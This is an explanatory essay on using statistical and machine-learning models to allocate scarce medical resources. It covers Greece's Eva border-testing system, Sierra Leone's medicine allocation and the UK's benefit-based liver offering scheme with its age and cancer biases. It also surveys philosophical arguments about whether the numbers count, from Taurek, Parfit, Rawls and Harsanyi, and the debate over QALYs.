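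In the summer of 2020, Greece could not test every traveller for COVID-19. To choose whom to test, it used Eva, a system described in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021). Eva ran from 6 August to 30 October and handled more than 40,000 households a day, according to INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*. Greece tested about 17% of them, Medical Xpress (2021) reports.

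Eva used travellers' country, region, age and gender, together with recent test results, to pick out those most likely to be infected. According to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing policies based on epidemiological measures would have, and those policies are a more realistic alternative.

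These comparisons are also estimates, since Greece did not run the other policies alongside Eva. But they are more reliable than comparisons of transplant rules. A transplant changes the outcome that a model has to predict, whereas testing a traveller doesn't change whether she is infected, so testing a sample of travellers from a region gives a fair idea of how many of the others have the virus.

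Greece also learned quickly whether its forecasts were right. The ASSET Center's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* points out that each day's choice of whom to test determines the next day's data. If officials had tested only travellers from places with known outbreaks, they would have missed new outbreaks elsewhere, so Eva kept some tests for travellers it had little data on. A transplant agency can't easily do the same, because another patient might die if it gave a heart to someone with a low predicted benefit to learn the outcome.

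The evidence from Sierra Leone is closer to a proper experiment. The government gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but clinics receive supplies only once a quarter, and some run out while others have medicines left over. Officials used to divide the stock with a spreadsheet, but district managers often changed its figures because they didn't trust them. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues replaced the spreadsheet with a model that predicts demand at each clinic and a program that divides the supply to minimize unmet demand.

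In the second quarter of 2023, the government introduced the system in 5 of its 16 districts, which it chose by a randomised schedule. It had already fixed how much the other districts would receive, so the new system could not improve its results by taking medicines from them. The researchers compared 312 clinics in the five districts with 746 elsewhere, weighting the comparison clinics so that their trend before the change matched that of the 312. Patients in the five districts received an estimated 19% more medicine than they would have under the old system. The abstract of *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning*, the dataset for the published *Nature* paper, gives the same estimate.

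This is good evidence that the new system as a whole did better than the old one, but weaker evidence about the model alone, because the government made other changes at the same time. The national agency began allocating supplies directly to clinics instead of sending them to districts to divide up, and staff had training sessions. Some of the gain may have come from these changes. The researchers measured medicines received, not deaths or illness.

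Chung and colleagues found a larger increase, 36%, in the three districts that followed the system's allocations most closely. This gives some support for deferring to the model, although with only three districts it is hard to rule out other explanations. Managers reviewed the allocations before they became final. *Deploying Decision-Aware Machine Learning for Real-World Health Systems*, an account by one of the researchers, describes the system as supporting planners' judgement, not replacing it.

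### Why simulated gains may shrink

Hospitals decline most of the hearts they are offered. Anagnostides and colleagues allowed for this when they compared the highest-benefit rule with the current one, but Zilberstein and colleagues assumed that hospitals accept every heart. In the earlier simulator, the highest-benefit rule gained about 23% more life-years when hospitals had to accept every offer. This could mean that hospitals are too cautious, or that surgeons refuse hearts for good reasons that the survival models don't capture. In the second case, forcing hospitals to accept would gain much less than 23%.

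Hospitals have their own reasons to refuse a transplant that a model recommends. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) explain that a national registry rates American transplant centres twice a year, partly by how many transplanted organs still work after one year. A bad rating can cost a centre its insurance contracts. A model might recommend a risky transplant because the patient could gain many years if it succeeds, but the centre might refuse because an early death would damage its rating. The researchers found that centres accepted slightly more hearts in May, just after a reporting period closes, which would fit with centres delaying risky operations until then. They caution that the effect is small and may have other causes.

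Doctors can also change a patient's treatment to move her up the list. The 2018 rule gave the second-highest level of urgency to patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that helps a failing heart. The share of transplant patients who had been on one beforehand rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The pumps can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs, so patients may have taken on extra risk to get a higher rank.

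Not every one of these decisions was an attempt to game the rule. The paper sets out the opposing view that a doctor who moves a patient up in this way may be correcting a crude rule that understates how ill she is. Whatever the motive, such decisions make simulations less reliable, because the simulator replays records that doctors created under the current rule. If a new model gives a higher rank to patients on a certain treatment, doctors will give that treatment to more patients, and receiving it will no longer predict what it used to. The researchers recommend relying on measurements that are harder to manipulate and auditing a random sample of cases. Doctors used the balloon pumps in response to a simple system of tiers, so the risk of gaming is no reason to prefer the current rule, though it is a reason to expect a new rule to perform less well than the simulation predicts.

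Centres also influence who appears in the records. About 20% of American heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the waiting list without dying or getting a transplant. For more than a third of them, the centre's stated reason was that they had become too sick. Removing such patients keeps their deaths out of the centre's figures and can lead a model to overestimate how long people survive without a transplant.

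Finally, models can become outdated as patients and medicine change. The heart models were trained partly on transplants from the 1980s, and doctors have since begun to replace balloon pumps with newer devices. In Sierra Leone, the researchers could retrain their model every quarter on what patients had just received. Heart transplant outcomes take much longer to observe, since half of recipients now live more than ten years. By the time anyone can check a ten-year forecast, the patients it was made for are no longer typical.

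A transplant agency could still learn more than it can from simulations by introducing a new rule region by region, in random order, as Sierra Leone did with its districts. Organs cross regional borders, which would make the comparison less clear, and counting life-years would take a decade. But within months the agency could see deaths on the waiting list, refused offers and changes in treatment.

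The gains below can't be ranked against each other, because the studies counted different things and compared the models with different alternatives.

| Resource | Current rule or other comparison | Model | Type of test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livers, US | MELD | Decision trees that predict death or becoming too ill within three months | Simulation (Bertsimas and colleagues) | About 418 fewer deaths a year |
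| Hearts, US | Tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, then waiting time | Highest predicted benefit | Simulation in which hospitals can decline (Anagnostides and colleagues) | 51% more life-years |
| Hearts, US | Same tiers | Predicted benefit, adjusted by a neural network | Simulation in which hospitals accept every offer (Zilberstein and colleagues) | 132% more life-years |
| Kidneys, US | Random choice between two recipients, not the current rule | Five survival models | Pairs of real transplants from the same donor, with some survival times estimated (Matsuura and colleagues) | About 2 more years of kidney function per transplant |
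| COVID-19 tests, Greece | Random testing; policies based on epidemiological measures | Eva | Real use, with estimated comparisons (Scimex) | 1.85 times as many infections found; 1.25 to 1.45 times as many |
| Medicines, Sierra Leone | Spreadsheet with managers' adjustments | Demand forecasts and an allocation program | Real use in 5 of 16 districts, chosen by a randomised schedule (Chung and colleagues) | 19% more medicine received |

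## What happened when the UK offered livers by predicted benefit?

In March 2018, for most adults on its liver waiting list, the UK began offering each liver to the patient who a model predicted would gain the most survival from it. American researchers have only simulated this approach with hearts. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), believe that nobody had offered organs by a statistical prediction of benefit before.

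### From local lists to a national one

Before 2018, the zone where a donor died determined which transplant centre received the liver, and doctors at that centre chose among their own patients, mostly by need. They measured need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score, or UKELD, which resembles MELD. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, researchers derived UKELD from the survival of patients on the UK list, and it predicted their outcomes better than MELD did. But a very ill patient could still miss out on a liver because the donor had died in another zone.

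NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that runs the system, set up a working group in November 2013 to compare ways of offering livers. According to the agency's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group's task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. If survival were counted only from the operation, a scheme could look successful by avoiding the sickest patients, because their deaths on the list would not count against it.

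The researchers fitted one model to predict survival on the waiting list and another to predict survival after a transplant. They then simulated allocation for patients whose records they had not used to fit either model. As Allen and colleagues describe, they ranked patients by need alone, by utility alone and by benefit, and compared the results with what had actually happened. Ranking by benefit gave the best combined result for deaths and life-years, and the working group recommended it in November 2014.

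### How the score works

The Transplant Benefit Score is the number of days of life a patient is expected to gain from a particular liver over the next five years. Each model gives a patient's chance of being alive on each future day. Adding up those chances over five years, or 1,826 days, gives the expected number of days alive. If a woman can expect 400 days without a transplant and 1,600 with a particular liver, her score for that liver is 1,200. If the next liver comes from an older donor and would give her 1,450 days, her score for it is 1,050. The computer therefore ranks the patients again for every liver, after leaving out those with the wrong blood group or body size.

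According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, statisticians built the original version's two prediction models from the records of 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012 and 3,484 people who had transplants in the same years. Both models are Cox regressions, like the American heart models.

Predicting survival without a transplant was the harder task, because doctors had generally given livers to the patients in most danger. Suppose four equally ill people are waiting, three of them get livers within a month, and the fourth then dies. If the statisticians stop counting the other three on the day of their operations, the illness looks less deadly than it is. They corrected for this by giving more weight to patients who had been likely to get a liver but were still waiting. The fourth patient had a one-in-four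 chance of still being on the list, so her death counts four times. Like the American estimates for hearts, the correction relies on the records showing why doctors chose the other three. The weighting also left the estimates with wide margins of error.

There was also very little data on long waits. Most patients have had a transplant, died or left the list within two and a half years, so predictions for years three to five rely on few cases. When the statisticians updated the model, the working group filled this gap with survival curves that it estimated from other registries and clinical knowledge.

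### Which livers the score governs

The score does not apply to livers donated after circulatory death, meaning after the donor's heart has stopped. The local centre gets the first offer of these livers, and its doctors may give one to any patient on their list. These livers are about twice as likely to fail.

Livers from brain-dead donors go through the national scheme, but some patients come before anyone with a score. They include people whose livers have suddenly failed, children with a liver tumour called hepatoblastoma, and people who need more than one organ. Livers from child donors go first to children. If an adult donor is under 45 and meets other criteria, surgeons try to split the liver. A child or small adult gets the left part, and the scheme offers the rest to an adult.

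The score also leaves out adults with "variant syndromes", who have a reason for a transplant that UKELD doesn't capture well. One such patient, quoted in a patient groups' statement, had itching so severe that she could hardly sleep. The computer randomly sends about one in ten of the remaining livers to this group and ranks its members by waiting time.

*National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring report of October 2025, records 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the UK in the scheme's first 90 months. In 2,389 of them, about 36%, the liver went to a patient with chronic liver disease or liver cancer who had been offered it by name. The 2,389 excludes offers made during the first Covid wave, when centres could choose any patient.

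Even when the score determines who is offered a liver, hospitals don't always accept the offer. Of the 4,419 livers sent down the main adult pathway, they accepted 54% for a named patient. Patients received a median of two named offers over the whole period, though one received 34. Doctors can override the score by refusing a liver for the named patient, but they can't give it to someone else on their hospital's list instead.

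### Did fewer people die?

Allen and colleagues report that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after joining the list improved. Survival after the operation did not get worse, so the fall in deaths did not come from giving livers to people who then died soon after surgery.

Over a longer period the results are less impressive. In the three years before the scheme that the monitoring report uses for comparison, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the new scheme the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has ranged from 9% to 14% under it.

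| Measure | Before the scheme | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died or became too ill within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |
| Patient survival one year after transplant | — | No significant difference |

About 950 adults join the list each year, so chance alone would typically move a rate of 10.5% by about one percentage point in either direction. A fall to 6% is much too large to be chance, though a rise to 12% could be. Even so, the rise shows that the scheme has not kept deaths below the old level every year.

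The score's effect on the early improvement is hard to separate from that of the national list, because the UK adopted both on the same day and no region kept the old system for comparison. A national list could save lives even if doctors still ranked patients by UKELD, because the sickest patient in the country would no longer depend on the donors in one zone. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list explains part of the gain.

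Later years are even harder to interpret. Covid disrupted transplants in 2020, and four centres temporarily closed to adults around the end of that year. Improvements in preserving livers, however, helped increase transplants. Transplants from donors whose hearts had stopped numbered 198 in the year before the scheme, and NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* gives 309 for 2024/25. The score didn't allocate these livers, but more of them means fewer people left waiting.

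The before-and-after figures are good evidence that the UK could switch to a benefit score without a disaster, and fair evidence that the changes as a whole reduced deaths at first. They don't show how much the model contributed compared with the other changes. Equal survival after one year also doesn't show that the scheme increased life-years, because most of the years a transplant adds come later.

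### Sarah Meredith and the age effect

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, she found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She had no way to appeal. She eventually found an online calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw how much her age counted against her. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

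Researchers then calculated scores for patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by the usual measures, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups, but the median benefit score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. Three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, and three-quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095. Trivedi's claim was therefore somewhat too strong, since some younger patients did score well, but many had to be extremely ill first. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour older patients in this way.

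The first three rows below use the median predictions from this research. The last two are an invented extension to 30 years.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days in the next five years without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Expected days in the next five years with one | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Difference | 1,336 days (3.7 years) | 712 days (1.9 years) |
| Invented gain from year 5 to year 30 | 6.8 years | 13.1 years |
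| Total gain over 30 years | 10.5 years | 15.0 years |

The differences in the third row are slightly larger than the gaps between the median scores because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians.

Over five years, the older group's predicted gain is 624 days more than the younger group's. The predictions without a transplant account for 598 of those days, and the predictions with a transplant account for 26. With a new liver, most people in both groups survive for close to the full five years, and the score doesn't count survival beyond that. A 30-year-old who would live to 60 with a transplant and a 65-year-old who would live to 72 therefore have almost the same predicted survival after the operation. Without a transplant, the 30-year-old is likely to survive longer, so her predicted benefit is smaller.

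For the 30-year calculation, suppose that 85% of both groups are alive five years after a transplant, and that these survivors live on average another 8 years if they are older and another 16 if they are younger. Without a transplant, suppose that none of the older patients and 17% of the younger ones survive five years, and that these younger survivors live another 3 years. The younger group then gains 15.0 years and the older group 10.5. With the other assumptions unchanged, the younger group would still gain more if its transplant survivors lived on average only 2.6 years longer after year five than the older survivors.

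The answer is less clear in real data. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who did and didn't get a transplant over a much longer horizon than five years. The average gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49 and 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69. On these figures, a longer horizon would remove most of the older patients' advantage but would not give the youngest adults priority. The averages also stop at a fixed horizon, so they may still leave out some of the youngest group's gain. Patients who got livers may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

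### Was the horizon the only cause?

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned officials that the five-year limit would understate what younger patients gain, and that the proposed rule took no account of the extra years lost when a young adult dies. It added that a long wait can damage a young person's career and chance of having a family. The scheme's developers said they chose five years because longer follow-up wasn't readily available. Narayanan and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by the score's developers discusses the limit but not its effect on younger patients.

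The researchers who analysed the Edinburgh patients also suggest that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. The model predicts that older patients will survive 263 days without a transplant and equally ill younger ones 861. Some of this gap is probably real, because older people tend to cope less well with serious illness. But if doctors used to find livers quickly for the younger patients who were deteriorating fastest, those left on the list would have been more stable, and the model would overestimate how long a young patient can safely wait.

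This affects how to repair the score. If the true waiting-list figure for the younger group were 500 days instead of 861, its benefit would rise from 712 days to 1,073 without any change to the five-year horizon. Extending the horizon would correct a mismatch between what the model predicts and its makers' aim of maximising survival, but the waiting-list predictions would need correcting even if five years were the right horizon. The agency's methods paper gives some reason for concern about those predictions, because the statisticians who updated the model chose its predictive factors using an analysis that left out the extra weighting for patients who had been likely to get a liver.

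Moving livers from younger to older patients also did some good. Death rates on the waiting list had differed by age, and afterwards they were about equal. People who think every patient should face the same risk of dying on the list could count this as a success, while those who want to save the most years of life could count it as a failure. The agency had promised longer survival as well as fewer deaths, so it can't defend the age effect by citing fewer deaths alone.

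Younger patients' complaints took a long time to have any effect. In 2022, patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts, told their charity, PSC Support, about very long waits, and some said they had been told the scheme disadvantaged them. The committee monitoring the scheme had raised no concerns about this disease. After speaking to Doug Thorburn, a senior liver specialist involved in running the scheme, PSC Support told patients that it had no reason to believe they were disadvantaged in the way reported. But people with the disease are typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, so a rule that gives young adults low scores also affects many of them.

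### Why cancer patients rarely got an offer

The scheme made a different kind of mistake with liver cancer. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. According to critics cited by Narayanan and colleagues, the model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so having cancer lowered a patient's predicted benefit from a transplant.

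The developers had fitted separate models for the two groups because tumour records were available only for some patients and years. They used data from 660 people for the cancer model and 3,859 for the other. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in other ways. According to the methods paper, they were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, but their livers worked better. Their median bilirubin was 21 micromoles per litre, compared with 57 in the other group, and 4% were in hospital, compared with 17%.

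Better liver function alone doesn't explain the error, since each model accounts for bilirubin. Each model also starts from its own baseline survival curve, and there was little information about cancer patients after two years. The curves also shifted a great deal depending on the starting year the statisticians chose. They chose 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it, then treated everyone who joined the list after 2012 as if they had joined in those years. Two curves made this way could each look reasonable but still give absurd results when doctors used them to compare patients with and without cancer.

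A single model for both groups would at least avoid two separate baselines. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a benefit score that measures everyone on one scale.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score against its critics in a letter to *The Lancet*, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. They also argued that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. In another letter, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, which the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients.

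These are good reasons not to assume that cancer patients should get more livers. A stable liver lowers a patient's need for a transplant, and a cancer that returns lowers the transplant's utility, so a correct benefit score might rank many of these patients low. But neither reason explains why the same patient should have better prospects on the waiting list after developing a tumour, and the score could contain this error even if it reduced total deaths.

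Correcting it took several years. The monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were receiving few offers, and in November 2019 the agency's liver advisory group agreed to set up a working group on updating the model. The agency's statisticians ran 14 simulations using patients from the scheme's first full financial year. They varied the data, the starting year and the survival curves, and counted deaths, life-years and how often a cancer patient ranked first. The agency introduced new estimates on 4 October 2022, more than four years after the scheme began. In April 2025, patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

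### Other changes along the way

One fault came from the software rather than the model. On 11 September 2019, when the agency introduced new schemes for kidneys and pancreases, an untested change also reached the liver software. It affected how many patients appeared by name when the computer matched them with a liver. The agency removed the change eight days later. Even a perfectly accurate score would have left patients at risk, because an offer also depends on the software that produces the list.

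Officials also changed the model after the 2022 update. Being in hospital was a statistically significant predictor in the data on patients without cancer, but the agency set its weight to zero in May 2023, after a discussion between the monitoring committee and senior members of the advisory group. The current rule therefore reflects committee decisions as well as statistics, and comparisons of the UK's results across years cover several versions of the score.

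### The review of 2025

The agency began a formal review and asked patients and doctors for their views. Seven patient organisations replied in April 2025. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but called for a clear, independently reviewed account of the calculation, a review of how it uses age, and more weight for years of life gained beyond the five-year limit. They also asked for the scheme to consider quality of life. One patient had waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to work or do anything but nap on the sofa. The score counts each of those days as a full day of life, so a long and miserable wait can lower a patient's priority.

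The review committee presented its draft recommendations to patients in September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's statement of 29 September 2025, describes the main ones:

- a simpler score based on need, with quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- an appeals process for patients who question their priority;
- a tool with which patients and doctors can calculate scores;
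- standard extra points for certain diagnoses, with cancer and variant syndromes brought into the same system.

Allocating livers by need would mean giving up the objective the agency chose in 2014, but the practical loss might be small. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the existing score already mostly measures need, because nearly everyone has similar predicted survival over the five years after a transplant. The Edinburgh figures support this, at least for differences between age groups. For the same reason, calling a new score "needs-based" would not by itself help younger patients. If it used the same waiting-list predictions, it would still put a 65-year-old expected to live 263 days ahead of a 35-year-old expected to live 861. The recommendation on age is therefore at least as important as the one on need.

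The recommendation on quality of life is harder to carry out. The committee acknowledged that doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in this setting, and a score based on patients' reports would give patients a reason to exaggerate. PSC Support backed the change anyway, arguing that the risk of death alone does not capture need. The charity also wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, until the new system had proved fair, because doctors had used these livers to help patients who ranked low on the allocation score.

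Past delays give patients reason to worry about how soon the recommendations will take effect. According to PSC Support, the draft review found that the agency had not carried out some changes it had agreed to more than five years earlier. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that statisticians were still examining the recommendations' likely effects. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation, but gave no date for replacing the score. Rowe is a liver specialist who had published criticism of the score, and Mumford heads the agency's transplant statistics.

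## Does a better outcome for society justify handing over the decision?

Any change to a ranking takes livers from some patients and gives them to others. In the UK, younger adults were among those who lost out. Supporters of a new rule usually reply that the gains are larger than the losses. In a hypothetical case, a new rule moves 10 livers a year from patients who would each gain 6 years of life to patients who would each gain 10. The first group loses 60 years in total and the second gains 100, for a net gain of 40 life-years.

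The argument for maximizing the total good starts from the premise that nobody's life matters more than anyone else's. If so, a year of life is worth the same whoever lives it, and an agency that cares equally about everyone should choose the rule that produces the most years of life.

The classic objection is that no single person receives the total benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that adding up benefits across society treats many separate people as if they were one. A woman who has a tooth pulled accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and she gets the benefit herself, but the patients who lose 6 years get nothing back from those who gain 10. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012), which cites Rawls, compares five people who are each in the same amount of pain with one person whose pain is five times as great. The total is the same, but one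 person suffers all of it only in the second case. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* still holds that when more people suffer the same loss, their losses should count for something.

### "Worse for whom?"

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, took the objection much further. He imagines owning a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it to survive, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks whom they are worse for. For David, his own death would be worse. None of the five would lose more than he would, and nobody suffers all five deaths, so Taurek sees no larger loss to prevent. If all six were strangers to him, he would flip a coin, and he would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

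Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. He thinks an outsider may take David's side in the same way, and so has no duty to save the five. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, point out that this conclusion is weaker than the view many readers attribute to him, that rescuers must always give everyone an equal chance.

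Few people agree with Taurek, though their disagreement doesn't show where his argument goes wrong. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) describes a survey in which 107 of 109 members of the public said they would save five people rather than one, and only two would toss a coin.

Parfit (1978) argues in *Innumerate Ethics* that David's permission to keep the drug does not extend to anyone else. David may keep it because it would save his own life, but an outsider who gave it to him would not be saving her own. The same is true of a transplant agency, which loses nothing whichever patient it picks.

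Parfit also defends adding together different people's pains, though Taurek says he can't understand what such a sum would be. Parfit replies that everybody understands that someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one. He argues that fifty people with one similar headache each suffer about as much in total as one person who has all fifty, even though no single person feels it all. On his view, saving the larger number gives each person equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

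People who accept adding up benefits and harms across people can still object to doing so in some cases. Parfit suggests that a person facing a much greater harm may have the most urgent claim, even if many smaller harms to others would be worse in total. For example, a hospital might have enough of a drug to give one patient 15 more years or 200 patients one more month each. The 200 would gain 16.7 years in total, so a rule that maximised life-years would let the one patient die, which many people would find very hard to defend to her.

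Livers rarely create such cases, because one liver usually goes to one person. In the invented case, each transfer means that one patient loses 6 years and another gains 10. Someone who refuses to add up different people's years can still prefer the new rule if she thinks the larger individual loss matters more. Taurek would deny that we have a duty even to prevent the larger loss, since he thinks we may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. But his view is much more extreme than distrust of totals.

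Tossing a coin also makes more sense when the outcomes are nearly equal. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that the number of people saved and equal chances both matter morally, so a coin toss may be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 but not between one person and five. For livers, if two candidates have predicted benefits of 1,200 and 1,199 days, tossing a coin gives up half a day of predicted benefit on average, far less than the likely error in either forecast.

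### Choosing before anyone knows their place

Taurek accepts that numbers can matter to people who make a rule in advance. He imagines islanders who buy a rescue ship together in case their volcano erupts. If none of them knows where they will be when it does, they can all agree to send the ship to the larger group, because this gives each islander the best chance of rescue. The economist John Harsanyi had built a general theory on a similar idea in the 1950s. He argued that an impartial person should judge a society as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it.

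This is the best repair to the argument from the total good, because it turns a sum that nobody enjoys into a prospect that everybody would want. Suppose there are 200 candidates on the list, and none of them knows who will gain or lose from the new rule. Each has a 10 in 200 chance of gaining 10 years and the same chance of losing 6:

(10/200 × 10) − (10/200 × 6) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 years

Each candidate can expect to gain about ten weeks, so everyone has a reason to choose the new rule.

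The calculation assumes that people care only about the average. In the earlier example, if candidate A gets the liver, A lives 5 years and B lives 2. If B gets it, A lives six months and B lives 12 years. Someone with an equal chance of being either would live 3.5 years on average if A gets the liver and 6.25 if B does. Harsanyi's reasoning favours giving it to B, if each year is worth the same to the person choosing. A cautious person might prefer to give it to A, to be sure of at least 2 years. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of society in ignorance would guard against the worst position, though Parfit notes that Rawls would not apply this principle to choices between individuals.

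*Save the Five* offers an argument for saving the larger number that doesn't rely on sums or a theory of self-interest. Six people are going to two islands, five to one and the sixth to the other. A die roll has settled who goes alone, but nobody knows the result, and a rescuer must send the only ship now. For any one of the six, considered by herself, the rescuer could arrange to save her only if she is alone or only if she is among the five. The second choice gives her a five-in-six chance instead of one in six and affects nobody else, so the rescuer should obviously make it. Making that choice for all six means sending the ship to the island with five people.

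The argument depends on nobody knowing who is on which island. *Save the Five* replies that learning a trivial fact, such as that the lone person is second alphabetically, could hardly cancel a duty to save the five. That seems right for a single rescue. But a diagnosis isn't trivial to a transplant candidate, because it can lower her score for every liver that becomes available, putting her in the lone person's position each time.

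Suppose everyone on the list of 200 knows that all ten losses will fall on the 50 candidates with a particular disease, and all ten gains will go to the other 150.

| | Candidates | Years gained | Years lost | Expected change for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who will gain or lose | 200 | 100 | 60 | +0.2 years |
| Candidates with the disease | 50 | 0 | 60 | −1.2 years |
| Everyone else | 150 | 100 | 0 | +0.67 years |

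The total still rises by 40 years, but none of the 50 has a selfish reason to agree. If six of the ten patients who gained also had the disease, the group would break even, so its members' self-interest depends on how the new rule distributes both gains and losses.

Taurek describes the same problem on his island. If most people live in the north, the few in the south know in advance that the ship will go north. He thinks the southerners could reasonably demand lower payments, other benefits in return, or a fairer policy. Parfit answers that the people who will benefit should pay the others' share. A transplant agency can't repay lost years with money, but it can sometimes compensate in kind, as UK doctors have done with livers that aren't allocated by the benefit score.

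A follower of Harsanyi could ask the 50 to imagine that they don't know their diagnosis either, which brings the expected gain back to 0.2 years each. A 25-year-old with a healthy liver really doesn't know which liver disease she will get, if any, so she has good reason to want the rule with the larger total. But someone born with an inherited liver disease was never in that position. To persuade her, the defender has to explain why she should be bound by an agreement she would have made only if she had known less about herself.

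### Comparing complaints

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a rule is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In the case of the 50, their conclusion depends on when they make the comparison.

Before any liver arrives, each of the 50 can complain that she can expect 1.2 fewer years under the new rule than under the old one. Each of the other 150 can complain that she can expect 0.67 fewer years if the old rule stays. Contractualists who judge by prospects would reject the new rule because the largest complaint is against it. Those who judge by results would accept it, because a patient who actually loses 6 years under the new rule has a smaller complaint than one who would have lost 10 under the old.

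Both approaches have difficulties. *Save the Five* notes that some contractualists who judge by results would have to favour an odd plan for the six islanders, only because it leaves some chance that all six survive and nobody has a complaint. The plan gives one person a one-in-six chance of rescue when she could have five in six. On average, 4.33 people would survive under it, compared with 5 if the ship went to the larger island.

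Judging by prospects avoids this, but the answer depends on how much people know, and a better model leaves less ignorance to appeal to. A crude forecast might identify only the 50 as likely losers. A very accurate one would identify the ten patients who will lose 6 years and the ten who will gain 10 years, so judging by prospects would give the same answer as judging by results.

The comparison can also include more than the years each person would gain. A woman who will die at 25 without a liver might have a stronger complaint than a man who will die at 60, even if he would gain more years from it. Contractualism can therefore allow allocation by benefit, but it requires the agency to justify the rule to the people who do worst under it, and a higher total benefit isn't a sufficient justification.

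### Disability and "double jeopardy"

A group known to lose out may already be worse off than other people. This concern was central to a long dispute about the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poor health counts as less, and death counts as 0.

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, argues that maximising QALYs exposes disabled people to double jeopardy, because their first misfortune becomes the reason for a second. Suppose treatment would let either of two accident victims live another 20 years, but one of them would be paraplegic. If each year with paraplegia counts as 0.7 QALYs, she would gain 14 QALYs and the other patient 20, so a rule that maximised QALYs would let her die.

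Harris also objects to counting years at all. He argues that each patient who wants to live stands to lose everything, so a health service should save as many lives as it can, not as many life-years. The invented rule is no better by this standard, because ten people get livers either way. Savulescu takes Harris's view to require tossing a coin between saving one life and saving five, but Harris wrote in 1987 that when not everyone can be saved, the first duty is to save as many lives as possible.

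Singer, McKie and colleagues defended QALYs in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*. Most people think it fair to give a heart to a patient who would live 38 more years rather than to one who would die of another disease after 20. Singer and his colleagues ask why a better quality of life can't also justify priority if a longer benefit can. *The double jeopardy objection to QALYs* (2014) argues that although a patient whose condition allows little improvement has suffered a tragedy, the unfairness lies in the world, not in the policy of helping the people who would benefit most.

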